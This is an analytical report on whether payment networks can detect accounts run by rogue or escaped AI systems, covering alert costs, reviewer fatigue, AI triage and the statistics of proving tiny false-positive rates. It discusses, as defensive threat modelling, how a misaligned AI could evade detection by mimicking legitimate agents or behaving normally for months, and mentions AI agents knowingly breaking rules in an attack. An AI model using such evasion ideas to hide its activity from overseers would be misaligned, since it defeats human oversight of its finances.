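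These rates show how one unusual agent could account for most of a bank's alerts, though they do not predict the number of alerts, because a bank would not investigate every session with a medium risk score. Suppose the detector in the reference case wrongly flags one ordinary agent account in 10,000, which gives about 1,000 false alerts. If 1% of the accounts switched to an agent like Instinct, and the detector flagged 96.8% of those, false alerts would rise to about 97,800. The bank could train its detector to ignore that agent's behavior, but the detector would then also miss a rogue AI that copied it.

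Arkose's finding of no attacks has limits. The company publishes only percentages and multiples, so outsiders can't tell how many Instinct or Muse sessions it examined. It could also have missed some misuse, since its chief executive, Kevin Gosschalk, told Hinton that when someone uses Muse to pay with a stolen card, the agent's own behaviour often doesn't reveal it. A rogue AI that spent money it had earned might not count as an attack. Arkose also has commercial interests here, since it sells a product for judging agents by their intent, and Meta is one of its customers.

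Of the sessions from agents it could name, Arkose classified 77.4% as legitimate. The other 22.6% came mostly from tools that anyone can run. Many of these sessions probably involved people using agents for fraud, which the reference case leaves out. If misuse were as common among the network's accounts, there would be 2.26 million misused accounts and 10 rogue ones. A detector that perfectly separated legitimate agents from all others would still leave reviewers with about 226,000 misused accounts for each rogue AI. The rate of misuse is probably lower among accounts than among sessions, since many fraudulent sessions are failed attempts to log in or register.

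A rogue AI might not appear in that 22.6%. Arkose counts only named products as AI agents and classes all other automation as bots, and it considers 7.9% of bot sessions legitimate. A rogue AI running on its own software would probably count as a bot, while one that had taken over a customer's Muse account would count as an agent.

Agents could help by identifying themselves, but few do. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*, reports that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions carried no verified identity, and that Muse appears to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. The main exception was ChatGPT's agent, which cryptographically signed 78.4% of its sessions. Such a signature proves which company runs the agent, but not who the user is or whether they approved the payment.

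An unsigned claim to be an agent is even weaker evidence that a visitor is legitimate. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that bots disguised as AI agents made 414,210 visits to one online marketplace to try stolen passwords. A website that trusted visitors because they claimed to be well-known agents would have let those bots in.

Evidence about what users want may also become scarcer. Hinton reports that Muse is due to get end-to-end encryption, which would prevent even Meta from reading a user's instructions. A bank that suspected a Muse account could then no longer find out from Meta what the customer had told the agent to do.

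Agents could in some ways be easier to screen than people. Millions of copies of one shopping assistant may behave more alike than millions of shoppers, so an unusual account could stand out more. Gosschalk said that Muse runs on a small set of stable device fingerprints, so large-scale abuse through it "piles up and surfaces quickly". A detector trained on legitimate agents might therefore have a lower false-positive rate than one trained on humans, though a single rogue account would not create such a pile-up.

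## When alerts cost more than they are worth

An alert can be informative and still not be worth reviewing. In the invented reference case, an alert from a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% multiplies the odds that an account is rogue by 800, but reviewers would still check about 1,250 innocent accounts for each rogue one. An alert is useless to a payment network when reviewing it costs more than the expected benefit.

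### The break-even point

Let *p* be the precision, *V* the benefit of catching a rogue account and *c* the cost of a review. Let *h* be the harm to a legitimate customer whom the network wrongly flags, for example by freezing a payment. Reviewing an alert is worthwhile when:

*p* × *V* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *h*

If wrongly flagged customers suffer no harm, this simplifies to *V* > *c* / *p*. The right-hand side is the cost of finding one rogue account, because 1 / *p* is the number of alerts reviewed for each one found. A network that values finding a rogue account at $1 million and spends $150 per review can afford 6,667 alerts per rogue account, which is a precision of 0.015%. If it also freezes every flagged account during the review, and each freeze costs an innocent customer $100, the limit falls to about 4,000.

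The rule applies to each additional group of alerts, because the average cost per rogue account can be low even when the additional alerts cost more than they are worth. Suppose a lower threshold raises the number of rogue accounts caught from 8 to 9 and the number of false alerts from 100 to 1,000. The average cost per rogue account is then about $17,000, but catching the ninth account took 901 extra reviews and cost $135,000.

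### What a review costs

Bank spending gives a rough upper bound on the cost of reviewing an AI agent's account, which nobody has published. The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute survey spent about $2.4 billion on anti-money-laundering compliance and reviewed 16 million alerts, or about $150 per alert. The average cost of reviewing an alert was lower, because the $2.4 billion also paid for other work, such as filing millions of routine cash reports.

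Staff time suggests a cost of about $43 per alert. In a later survey of 15 large banks, Bank Policy Institute (2024) found that the banks spent 21.41 staff hours for each SAR they filed, including time on alerts that led to no report. At the older survey's ratio of 25 alerts per SAR, that is 51 minutes per alert. FinCEN valued such work at about $50 an hour in 2020.

FinCEN's own cost estimate was far lower. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2020) reports that FinCEN assumed banks spent 1.8 million hours evaluating 5.56 million cases. Sidley's *FinCEN looks to financial industry for comment on burden imposed* (2020) gives FinCEN's total as $90.8 million, or about $16 per case. But FinCEN left out the work of reviewing alerts and turning them into cases, and it did so again in its 2024 estimate, as BPI, ICBA, FTA, SIFMA and AGA (2024) complained in a joint letter. These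 trade groups benefit from a high estimate, but the omitted work is the main cost to count when judging whether alerts are worthwhile.

The next table uses a cost of $150 per alert. The last column assumes that each employee handles 1,140 alerts a year, which is the survey's 16 million alerts divided by its 14,000 compliance staff.

| False-positive rate | Cost of one sweep | Cost per rogue account found | Staff-years per sweep |
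|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | $15 million | $1.9 million | 88 |
| 0.1% | $1.5 million | $188,000 | 9 |
| 0.01% | $151,000 | $19,000 | 0.9 |
| 0.001% | $16,000 | $2,000 | 0.1 |
| 0.0001% | $2,700 | $340 | 0.02 |

At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, fewer than one alert in 100 is real, but $19,000 is a reasonable price for stopping an account that would have done $1 million of harm. If the network swept daily, though, and the detector's errors were independent from day to day, a year of reviews at the same false-positive rate would cost $55 million, or $5.5 million for each of the 10 rogue accounts. Low precision is therefore easiest to justify when the harm is great and sweeps are infrequent.

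### Limited staff and other work

A network may be willing to pay for reviews but lack the people to do them. Daily sweeps at a false-positive rate of 0.1% would need about 3,200 staff. The review pace assumed in that estimate seems realistic for a small team too. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a money-mule detection system whose three full-time analysts received 302 alerts in a month, equivalent to about 1,200 per analyst a year.

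A backlog builds up when alerts arrive faster than analysts can clear them. New York's financial regulator found serious failings at Block, the company behind the payment service Cash App (NYDFS, 2025). Block's backlog grew from 18,000 alerts in 2018 to over 169,000 by 2020, according to BankersOnline, partly because Block had failed to predict how many alerts its growing customer base would generate. Block filed some suspicious activity reports more than a year after the alert, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). A payment network could develop a similar backlog if it fails to predict how many alerts a growing number of agent accounts will generate.

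A network that cannot review every alert misses rogue accounts that its detector has already flagged. If it can check only 1,000 of the 10,008 alerts from a sweep, and the detector's scores don't help it choose which ones to check, it will find 0.8 rogue accounts on average instead of 8.

Reviewing these alerts also takes analysts away from other work. With the new system, the money-mule team's "yield rate", apparently the share of alerts worth pursuing, was 89%, or about 270 alerts in the month. The same three people would need 33 months to review the alerts from one sweep of the reference case at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In that time they would find at most 8 rogue accounts and, at that month's rate, miss almost 9,000 useful alerts about mules.

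Large banks get much less from an average alert, so they would give up less by moving analysts to the search for rogue AI. Reviewers in that search check 1,251 alerts per rogue account. At the rates in the 2017 survey, that many of a large bank's usual alerts would have produced about 50 SARs and two follow-ups by law enforcement. Moving analysts makes sense for such a bank only if one rogue account matters more than those results.

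### What catching one account is worth

The benefit in the rule is the harm that a review prevents, which may be much less than the harm the AI system could do. Suppose a rogue account would contribute to $1 million of harm. If there is an even chance that the review ends before the money leaves, the expected benefit is $500,000. If the system also has other accounts, so that closing this one prevents only a fifth of the harm, the expected benefit drops to $100,000. The network can then afford 667 alerts per rogue account, rather than the 6,667 that preventing the full $1 million would justify, and a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% is no longer worth its cost.

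Freezing accounts before the review would save more of the money, but thousands of innocent customers would have their accounts frozen too. If a rogue AI has several accounts that share a source of funds, one confirmed account could lead investigators to the others. Catching the first would then prevent more harm than that account could do alone.

### How well people spot rare targets

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer who opens a rogue account's file will recognise the account as rogue. Experiments on visual search suggest that people often miss rare targets, even when looking straight at them.

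The most realistic of these tests took place in a hospital. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the scans the radiologists saw in that period showed cancer. Six of them later read all 100 scans in a laboratory, where half showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The settings also differed in that the laboratory readers knew they were in a study, but Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

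Analysts may miss even rarer targets much more often. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed data from a phone game in which players search X-ray images of luggage for 78 kinds of forbidden item. According to *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a summary from APS, a psychologists' association, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players have less at stake than bank analysts, but an analyst looking for rogue AI would also be searching for more common targets at the same time, namely thieves, mules and launderers.

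For a reviewer, the rarity that matters is the share of alerts that are real. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, that share is 0.08%, about as rare as the game's rarest items. At 0.01%, it is 0.8%, close to the cancer rate in the clinic. If reviewers did as well as the people in those studies, the recall of the whole system would be the detector's recall multiplied by theirs:

| False-positive rate | Detector's recall | Reviewers' recall | Rogue accounts found, out of 10 | Cost of each |
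|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 80% | 27% | 2.2 | $695,000 |
| 0.01% | 80% | 70% | 5.6 | $27,000 |

A tenfold reduction in false alerts would then cut the cost of catching each rogue account by a factor of about 26, because reviewers would read fewer files and miss fewer rogue accounts.

The numbers are only a rough guide, because reading an account's history for ten minutes is a different task from glancing at an image. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses when lesions were rare, possibly because the task was easy. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff found that people answer faster when targets are rare, and that many of the resulting misses disappear if people can correct their answers. Bank analysts can usually correct theirs by reopening a file, but they need a reason to do so.

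The wider evidence still favours a real effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from other items hardly changed. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The average may be too high because the largest effects came from small studies. Few studies used targets rarer than 1%.

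Caruso and colleagues also found that the effect was larger when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. Bank analysts seldom learn that, so they may not become as reluctant as the radiologists and gamers did. A lack of feedback could also help explain why *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* found no significant drop in the share of attacks caught when 86% of alarms were false. Its volunteers got no feedback, and one reported escalating doubtful alarms so that no threat would "go unnoticed". Escalating doubtful alarms helps catch attacks but sends more innocent cases to senior analysts. The same paper cites an earlier experiment with phishing emails in which people missed more attacks, but only when 99% of the messages were harmless.

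Boredom is probably one reason people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets present in either 10% or 50% of images and reached the conclusion in their paper's title, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

One remedy is to plant known targets among the real work, as airports do when they project fake weapons into X-ray images of bags. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, gave 102 students 250 images to search, 10% of which contained the target. Students found more of the real targets when the experimenters added 50 images with known targets and pointed out those targets afterwards. In a further experiment with two kinds of target, detection improved mainly for the kind that appeared most often in the planted images. A bank would have to guess what a rogue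 account looks like in order to plant one, and reviewers might get better only at spotting accounts that match its guesses.

### The argument from catastrophic stakes

Some harms might be large enough to justify a very large number of false alerts. Suppose one rogue account in 10,000 would lead to a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. Each rogue account then carries an expected harm of $100 million. If catching an account prevented all of that harm, the network could afford 667,000 alerts per catch. Even a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would be well worth using, at $1.9 million per catch. Banks already accept very low hit rates where governments consider the stakes high. The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute survey employed over 915 people and spent roughly $173 million on US sanctions compliance, although the median rate of true matches was one in 2.5 million.

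The argument justifies far more false alerts than a bank would accept for ordinary fraud, but not an unlimited number. Reviewing all 10 million accounts would cost $1.5 billion. Even if reviewers recognised all 10 rogue accounts, that would be $150 million for each one, more than the $100 million at stake.

The $100 million figure is also the most doubtful part of the calculation. A system capable of causing a catastrophe could probably continue after losing any one account. If closing one account removed only 1% of the expected harm, catching it would be worth $1 million, and the detector with a 1% false-positive rate would no longer pay for itself.

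High stakes raise the value of every other precaution too. If spending $15 million on security at AI laboratories would prevent more escapes than one sweep would catch, the laboratories should get the money, and a larger possible catastrophe strengthens the case for doing so. To justify the sweep, supporters would have to show that it reduces the risk more per dollar than the alternatives, and nobody has the data to show that.

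The Wolfsberg Group, an association of 12 global banks, similarly warns that "aiming for 100% recall" in detecting money laundering is likely to produce an ineffective system, according to a statement quoted by Consumer Finance Monitor. The banks have an interest in filing fewer reports, but the experiments on rare targets support their warning, since a flood of false alerts can make reviewers miss the real ones.

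The argument for a sweep is much stronger after a specific warning. If an AI company reported that a model had escaped and might control 500 accounts on the network, a single sweep at a false-positive rate of 1% would still cost about $15 million. But the detector would flag about 400 of those accounts, at about $38,000 each, and reviewers would know what to look for.

### Letting AI do the first review

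If an AI system could clear most false alerts for a few cents each, people would only need to see the rest. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues tested this on 1,247 computer security alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. The AI systems could search the network's logs before closing an alert or passing it to a person.

Five common designs cost between 1.6 and 10.7 cents per alert and missed 40% to 70% of the attacks. They often took an empty search as a sign that the activity was harmless. One design closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when they returned something. A new agent account has little history to search, so a bank's AI reviewer could make the same mistake.

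Tsegai and colleagues then built a more structured system. One AI agent gathers evidence and proposes a decision, a second challenges the proposal without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third decides. The system requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it to a person. It cost 10.9 cents and took 12.7 seconds per alert, missed 3.1% of the attacks and passed 18.4% of all alerts to people. These results imply that it wrongly passed on about 1.2% of the harmless alerts.

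In the reference case, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an AI with those error rates would reduce 10,008 alerts to about 125, nearly eight of them real. One sweep would cost about $20,000, or $2,600 per rogue account, instead of $1.5 million. Reviewers would see a real case in every 16 files, so they would be less likely to miss one. Faster screening would also leave a rogue AI less time to move its money.

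However, the test was easier than a search for rogue accounts would be. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A program that passed on every alert from those two rules would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts, with no false alarms. The structured system caught one of the five attack alerts that came from service scanning or privilege escalation, the two rarest kinds of attack in the test. Five alerts are too few to give a reliable rate, but a rogue AI account would be even rarer and less familiar than these attacks.

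Results on money laundering are also mixed. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) found that language models on their own did not compete with the best ways of sorting alerts, although a system that also retrieved evidence for the model performed best. Tsegai and colleagues used GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and models have improved quickly since, so a network could probably do better today. But an AI reviewer is in effect a second test, and it saves less if it misjudges the same accounts as the detector.

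Even with cheap AI review, a good detector would still be necessary. AI could review all 10 million accounts for $1.1 million, at 10.9 cents each. But with the same 1.2% error rate, it would send about 117,000 innocent accounts to human reviewers, which would cost another $17.6 million.

### Which false-positive rates are usable

The last table compares the cost of finding a rogue account with three possible values of finding one: $50,000, $1 million and the $100 million from the argument about catastrophe. A rate is "usable" if the cost is less than a tenth of the value (an arbitrary cutoff), "costly" if it is between a tenth and the full value, and "useless" if it is more than the full value.

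People do all the reviewing, at $150 per review, and recognise every rogue account in time. The daily-sweep columns cover a year in which errors are independent from day to day and the network finds all 10 rogue accounts.

| False-positive rate | One sweep, catch worth $50,000 | One sweep, catch worth $1 million | Daily sweeps, catch worth $1 million | Daily sweeps, catch worth $100 million |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
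| 1% | useless | useless | useless | useless |
| 0.1% | useless | costly | useless | costly |
| 0.01% | costly | usable | useless | usable |
| 0.001% | usable | usable | costly | usable |
| 0.0001% | usable | usable | usable | usable |

If the detector flagged the same innocent accounts every day and reviewers didn't recheck them, daily sweeps would cost little more than a single sweep. AI review with the error rates from the security test would cut the cost per rogue account about 75-fold in the top two rows. With AI review, a false-positive rate of 1% would cost $24,000 per rogue account in a single sweep, close to the cost of a 0.01% rate with human reviewers alone.

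## Testing a claimed false-positive rate of one in a million

A payment network that checks its accounts daily needs a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 or one in a million, unless each rogue account would do enormous harm. Proving a vendor's claim to such a rate takes a huge test, because a small one would probably produce no false alarms even if the true rate were much higher.

### The rule of three

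Suppose a vendor runs a detector on *n* legitimate accounts and gets no false alarms. If the false-positive rate is *f* and the accounts are independent of one another, the chance of that result is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The vendor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the one for which:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *f* is small, ln(1 − *f*) is almost exactly −*f*, so *f* is about 3 / *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

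Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, used it to caution surgeons who reported no disasters in their operations. None of the published series they checked included a blood-vessel injury that led to a patient's death or the loss of a limb, but the upper limits on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the number of patients.

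To support a claim of one in a million, a vendor therefore needs to test its detector on 3 million legitimate accounts without a false alarm. If there is one false alarm, it needs about 4.7 million accounts. The detector's true rate also has to be well below one in a million for it to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate were exactly one in a million, the detector would raise at least one false alarm in 95% of tests on 3 million accounts. Even at one in 10 million, it would fail about a quarter of those tests.

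The rule of three gives only an upper limit on the false-positive rate. Measuring the rate takes more accounts, because the test has to produce enough false alarms to estimate it from. Iyer (2015), in *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, explains the "rule of 30", under which 30 errors are enough to be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one. *On the Reliability of Biometric Datasets* (2025) gives a minimum sample size of 370 divided by the error rate for 95% confidence of being within 10%.

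| False-positive rate | Accounts needed to support it, with no false alarms | To measure it within 30% | To measure it within 10% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 30,000 | 370,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3.7 million |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 3 million | 37 million |
| 0.0001% | 3 million | 30 million | 370 million |

The bottom row requires up to 37 times as many accounts as the reference case has. Project Hertha's simulated test had about 250,000 accounts, so it could not have supported a false-positive rate lower than about 1 in 83,000.

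Face recognition researchers test at false match rates of one in a million. That rate is the default in a comparison of more than 350 algorithms by NIST, the US standards agency, according to Biometric Update. This is possible because a face matcher compares pairs of people, and *N* people form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, as *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity* (2023) explains. Photographs of 2,450 people give 3 million pairs, although the pairs are not fully independent. A detector that checks accounts one at a time gets only 2,450 tests from 2,450 accounts.

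### Accounts that run the same agent

Accounts run by copies of one agent are not independent, because a detector that wrongly flags one copy is more likely to flag the others. *Biometric Testing Best Practices*, a 2002 guide by Mansfield and Wayman, makes the same point about people: ten samples from each of 100 volunteers are worth less than one sample from each of 1,000.

The usual correction divides the number of accounts by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of accounts per agent product and *ρ* is the correlation between two accounts of the same product. Suppose 30 products run 100,000 test accounts each, and *ρ* is 0.001. Once the detector has flagged one account, its chance of flagging another of the same product is then about one in 1,000 instead of one in a million. The 3 million accounts count as about 30,000 independent tests, and a test with no false alarms supports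 a rate of about 1 in 10,000.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns that this correction is approximate and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets each product have its own false-positive rate. Here, that model gives an upper limit of about 1 in 46,000, more than 20 times the claimed one in a million. If copies of a product always behaved identically, each product would count as one observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) notes for groups of related test questions. The 3 million accounts would then amount to 30 observations, and the upper limit would be about 10%.

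With so few products, even the corrected figures are unreliable. *GYROval* (2026), a test of language models' cultural values, cites about 50 groups as the minimum for standard corrections. With 11 to 20 groups, tests designed to give a false result 5% of the time give one 8% to 12% of the time.

A vendor would therefore learn more by adding products to the test than by adding accounts, and should include products that the detector did not see in training. *Who Sent It or How It Moved?* (2026) found that detectors' results on Elliptic2, a money-laundering benchmark, came mainly from information about who had sent the money. The structural patterns of laundering that the detectors had learned worked poorly on new senders. A detector of rogue accounts could likewise do well by recognising familiar shopping assistants, but mistakenly flag a new one.

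A new release of an agent can also invalidate the result. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *AGENT-RISK* that even an undeclared change to the model behind an unchanged name can make earlier records unrepresentative. The network could repeat the test for each release, but a release would need at least 3 million accounts to reach the one-in-a-million standard by itself, and the reference network has room for only three releases of that size.

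### Accounts known to be legitimate

The rule of three assumes that every account in the test is legitimate. Checking 3 million accounts by hand, at $150 each, would cost $450 million, and reviewers would still make mistakes. *Biometric Testing Best Practices* warns that errors in collecting and labelling data can easily exceed the errors of the device being tested. Three mislabelled accounts would invalidate a test of a one-in-a-million rate.

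If the network skipped the checks and drew 3 million accounts at random, about three of them would be rogue in the reference case. A detector with 80% recall would flag at least one rogue account in about 94% of such samples. If reviewers wrongly cleared that account, the detector would fail the test even if it had raised no false alarms.

Old bank records have the same flaw because they list undetected launderers as legitimate. *AMLgentex* (2025), which simulates money laundering, also models cases that investigators wrongly closed. In *KONTOGRAPH*'s simulation, only 14.5% of criminal payments get a confirmed label, and evasive schemes are confirmed about half as often as standard ones. A detector trained on such labels learns to classify the best-hidden criminals as normal customers.

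Removing every account that an older system had flagged would make the data cleaner. It would also remove many of the odd but innocent accounts that cause false alarms, so the measured false-positive rate would be too low.

A network can avoid the labelling problem by running the detector on all its accounts and counting the alerts. If a sweep of 10 million accounts raises 18 alerts, at most 18 legitimate accounts were flagged, so the false-positive rate in that sweep was no higher than about 1.8 in a million, even if nobody knows which alerts were real. A vendor without access to a large network cannot run this test before a sale, and the result may not hold after the next agent release. A low number of alerts does not measure recall, since a detector that never flags anything would pass.

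### Recall from a handful of cases

Measuring recall requires known rogue accounts, and no bank has confirmed any. Suppose investigators find five by other means, such as a warning from an AI company, and the detector had flagged four of them. Its measured recall would be 80%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 28% to 99%. With 28% recall, the detector would find about three of the 10 rogue accounts in the reference case instead of eight.

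| Known cases flagged | Measured recall | 95% confidence interval |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 28% to 99% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 44% to 97% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |

These intervals come from the exact binomial formula. The textbook shortcut, which assumes a bell curve, would give 45% to 115% for a result of four out of five. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against that shortcut for AI tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

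Even the exact intervals are too narrow if the cases are related. Five accounts run by one escaped system might all be easy to catch for the same reason, so catching them would be weak evidence that the detector would catch the next system. Investigators are also more likely to find careless rogue accounts than careful ones, so recall on known cases is probably higher than recall on all rogue accounts.

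### Simulated rogue accounts

A bank with no real cases could give AI agents test accounts, tell them to earn money and hide the proceeds, and see whether the detector flags them. Hundreds of such accounts would give a narrow confidence interval for the detection rate, but only for agents that behave like the ones in the test.

*Biometric Testing Best Practices* rejects artificial images as test data, partly because they favour systems that model images the same way as the program that made them. *KONTOGRAPH* lists a similar weakness among its limitations. One author designed both the simulated crimes and the detector, so the crimes may be easier to spot than real ones.

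Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that detectors of strategic deception in AI are also hard to test, because researchers lack examples they can confidently label. Strategic deception means deliberately creating a false belief to achieve something. A model told to deceive may only be playing a role, and one trained to misbehave when it sees a certain phrase may be following a reflex, like an opossum playing dead. Models trained to lie often make little effort to conceal it and may admit it when asked.

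A bank's task is easier in one way, because it needs to recognise suspicious payments rather than intentions. But unlike an agent following a tester's script, a misaligned AI might study the bank's rules, behave normally for months or choose a method that no tester had considered. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 have since provided real examples of AI systems knowingly breaking rules, but they do not show how such a system would run a payment account.

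Smith and colleagues argue only that nobody can yet test whether detectors trained on simple cases work on real ones. A simulation is therefore more informative when the detector does badly. If the detector misses agents that barely try to hide, a bank has good reason to expect it to miss cleverer ones. A high score is much weaker evidence that it will catch them.

Testers can also overcount their attempts. If an expert tries 100 ways of evading a detector and adjusts each one after seeing the last result, Kaur counts that as one trial. A second trial would require a different tester to start again without knowing what the first learned.

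### What finding no rogue accounts proves

Suppose the network sweeps all 10 million accounts, and reviewers check every alert and confirm no rogue accounts. If the network had *N* rogue accounts on average, and the detector and reviewers together had a recall of *r*, they would confirm *N* × *r* on average. Since they confirmed none, the rule of three puts an upper limit of 3 on *N* × *r*, so the upper limit on *N* is 3 / *r*.

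| Combined recall | Upper limit on rogue accounts |
|---:|---:|
| 80% | 4 |
| 50% | 6 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 5% | 60 |
| 1% | 300 |

These are limits on the long-run average. The limits on the number present during that one sweep are slightly lower, at 1 account if recall is 80% and 58 if it is 5%.

The sweep cannot show which row applies. Kaur argues that a clean result can't be weighed without a "positive control", a known case that shows how often the test detects what it is looking for. For a bank, that would mean real or simulated rogue accounts, with the problems described above. Reviewers' mistakes also lower recall. If the detector flags 80% of rogue accounts but reviewers recognise only 27% of those, the rate at which players recognised the rarest items in the luggage game, combined recall is 22% and the upper limit is 14.

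Suppose a bank considers it equally likely that it has 10 rogue accounts or none. With 80% recall, a sweep would miss all 10 about once in 10 million times, so a clean result would make the bank almost certain that it has none. With 5% recall, a sweep would miss all 10 about 60% of the time, so a clean result should raise the bank's confidence that it has none only from 50% to 63%.

The calculation also assumes that the detector catches or misses each account independently. If it missed all 500 identical copies one time in five, as in the earlier example, a search that found nothing could not rule out even 500 rogue accounts with 95% confidence.

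A bank also should not use the upper limit as a cautious estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that this can backfire when the number is used in further calculations. If a bank assumed 60 rogue accounts instead of 10, it would expect up to six times as many of its alerts to be real, and might buy a detector not worth its cost.

### Measures that hide false alarms

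Like accuracy, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) misleads when targets are this rare. The ROC curve shows how recall rises with the false-positive rate as the threshold is lowered. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen rogue account scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

The AUC gives equal weight to every part of the false-positive scale. Rates below 0.001% take up only one hundred-thousandth of the graph's width, so a detector's performance there barely affects the total. Consider two detectors in the reference case:

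- The first ranks every rogue account above 99% of legitimate ones but below the other 1%. Its AUC is 0.99, but reviewers would have to check 100,000 innocent accounts before reaching the first rogue one.
- The second gives five rogue accounts the highest scores of all and ranks the other five no better than chance. Its AUC is only 0.75, but it finds five rogue accounts with no false alarms.

Privacy researchers have run into this problem when testing whether an attacker can tell that a particular record was in an AI model's training data. *ImpMIA* (2025) compares two attacks with nearly the same AUC, about 0.81. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, one identified 2.76% of the training records and the other 0.11%.

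Precision on a test set can mislead too. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) reports recall at the threshold where 90% of alerts are real, in data where about one transaction in 1,000 is laundering. If the base rate were one in a million, only 0.9% of alerts from a detector with the same error rates would be real.

A bank comparing detectors would learn more from these figures:

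- **False alarms as counts.** "None in 3 million accounts" shows how strong the evidence is, whereas "0%" does not. The report should also give the upper limit and the number of agent products and releases tested. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave both exact counts for a harm rate.
- **Recall at a fixed, very low false-positive rate.** *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) suggests rates such as 0.1% or 0.001%, along with an ROC curve on a logarithmic scale, which gives each tenfold drop in the rate the same width. *LeakBoost* (2026) adds the area under only the low end of the curve. Recall needs a confidence interval and a description of the test cases.
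- **Results within the review budget.** The Rwandan study counts alerts per 10,000 transactions and the share of laundering among the highest-scoring ones. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), on insurance, uses the share of laundering cases caught with a limited number of investigations. Its "laundering cases" are claims that the insurer itself denied and reported, so the measure partly shows how well the detector copies the insurer's past decisions.

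US regulators do not require banks to obtain these figures. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces new guidance from three federal banking agencies, which replaces their earlier advice on testing models, including those used to detect money laundering. The new guidance covers validation but sets no enforceable standards. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, so it would not apply to a detector built on a large language model.

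## Ways to raise the share of real alerts

In the reference case, an alert has to multiply the odds that an account is rogue by about a million for half the flagged accounts to be rogue. Even at a strict threshold, Project Hertha's detector for payment systems multiplied the odds by only about 1,900. A network can narrow the gap with further tests, which multiply the odds again. It can also screen a smaller group in which rogue accounts are more common, so the odds start higher.

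### Several tests in a row

Under the odds form of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratios of successive tests multiply if the tests make their mistakes independently. Three tests with ratios of 100 each therefore turn odds of one in a million into even odds. Suppose each test flags 80% of rogue accounts and 0.8% of legitimate ones, and each later test examines only the accounts that the one before it flagged:

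| | Rogue accounts left | Legitimate accounts left | Share that are rogue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before testing | 10 | 9,999,990 | 0.0001% |
| After one test | 8 | 80,000 | 0.01% |
| After two tests | 6.4 | 640 | 1% |
| After three tests | 5.1 | 5.1 | 50% |

This raises precision but lowers recall. Each test misses a fifth of the rogue accounts that reach it, so the network detects only half of all rogue accounts.

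Independent tests are also hard to find. An innocent account that fails one test is usually odd, and the same oddity may make it fail the next test. A trading agent that pays new wallets at night could fail tests of payment times, new payees and how quickly money leaves. If the second and third tests each wrongly flag 8% of the innocent accounts that reach them, their ratios fall from 100 to 10. All three tests then flag 512 innocent accounts and the 5.1 rogue ones, so only 1% of the flagged accounts are rogue.

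Improvements at real banks have been by factors closer to 10 than to 100. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of compliance technology, cites a model tested at the Norwegian bank DNB that cut manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases. If both figures refer to the same alerts, the share of reviews that found a suspicious case rose by a factor of about 1.6. In the money-mule system described earlier, the share of useful alerts rose from 61% under the old rules to 89%, according to *Detection, Attribution, Narration*. That is a fivefold gain in the odds that an alert is useful, and the same gain would raise a precision of 0.08% to only 0.4%.

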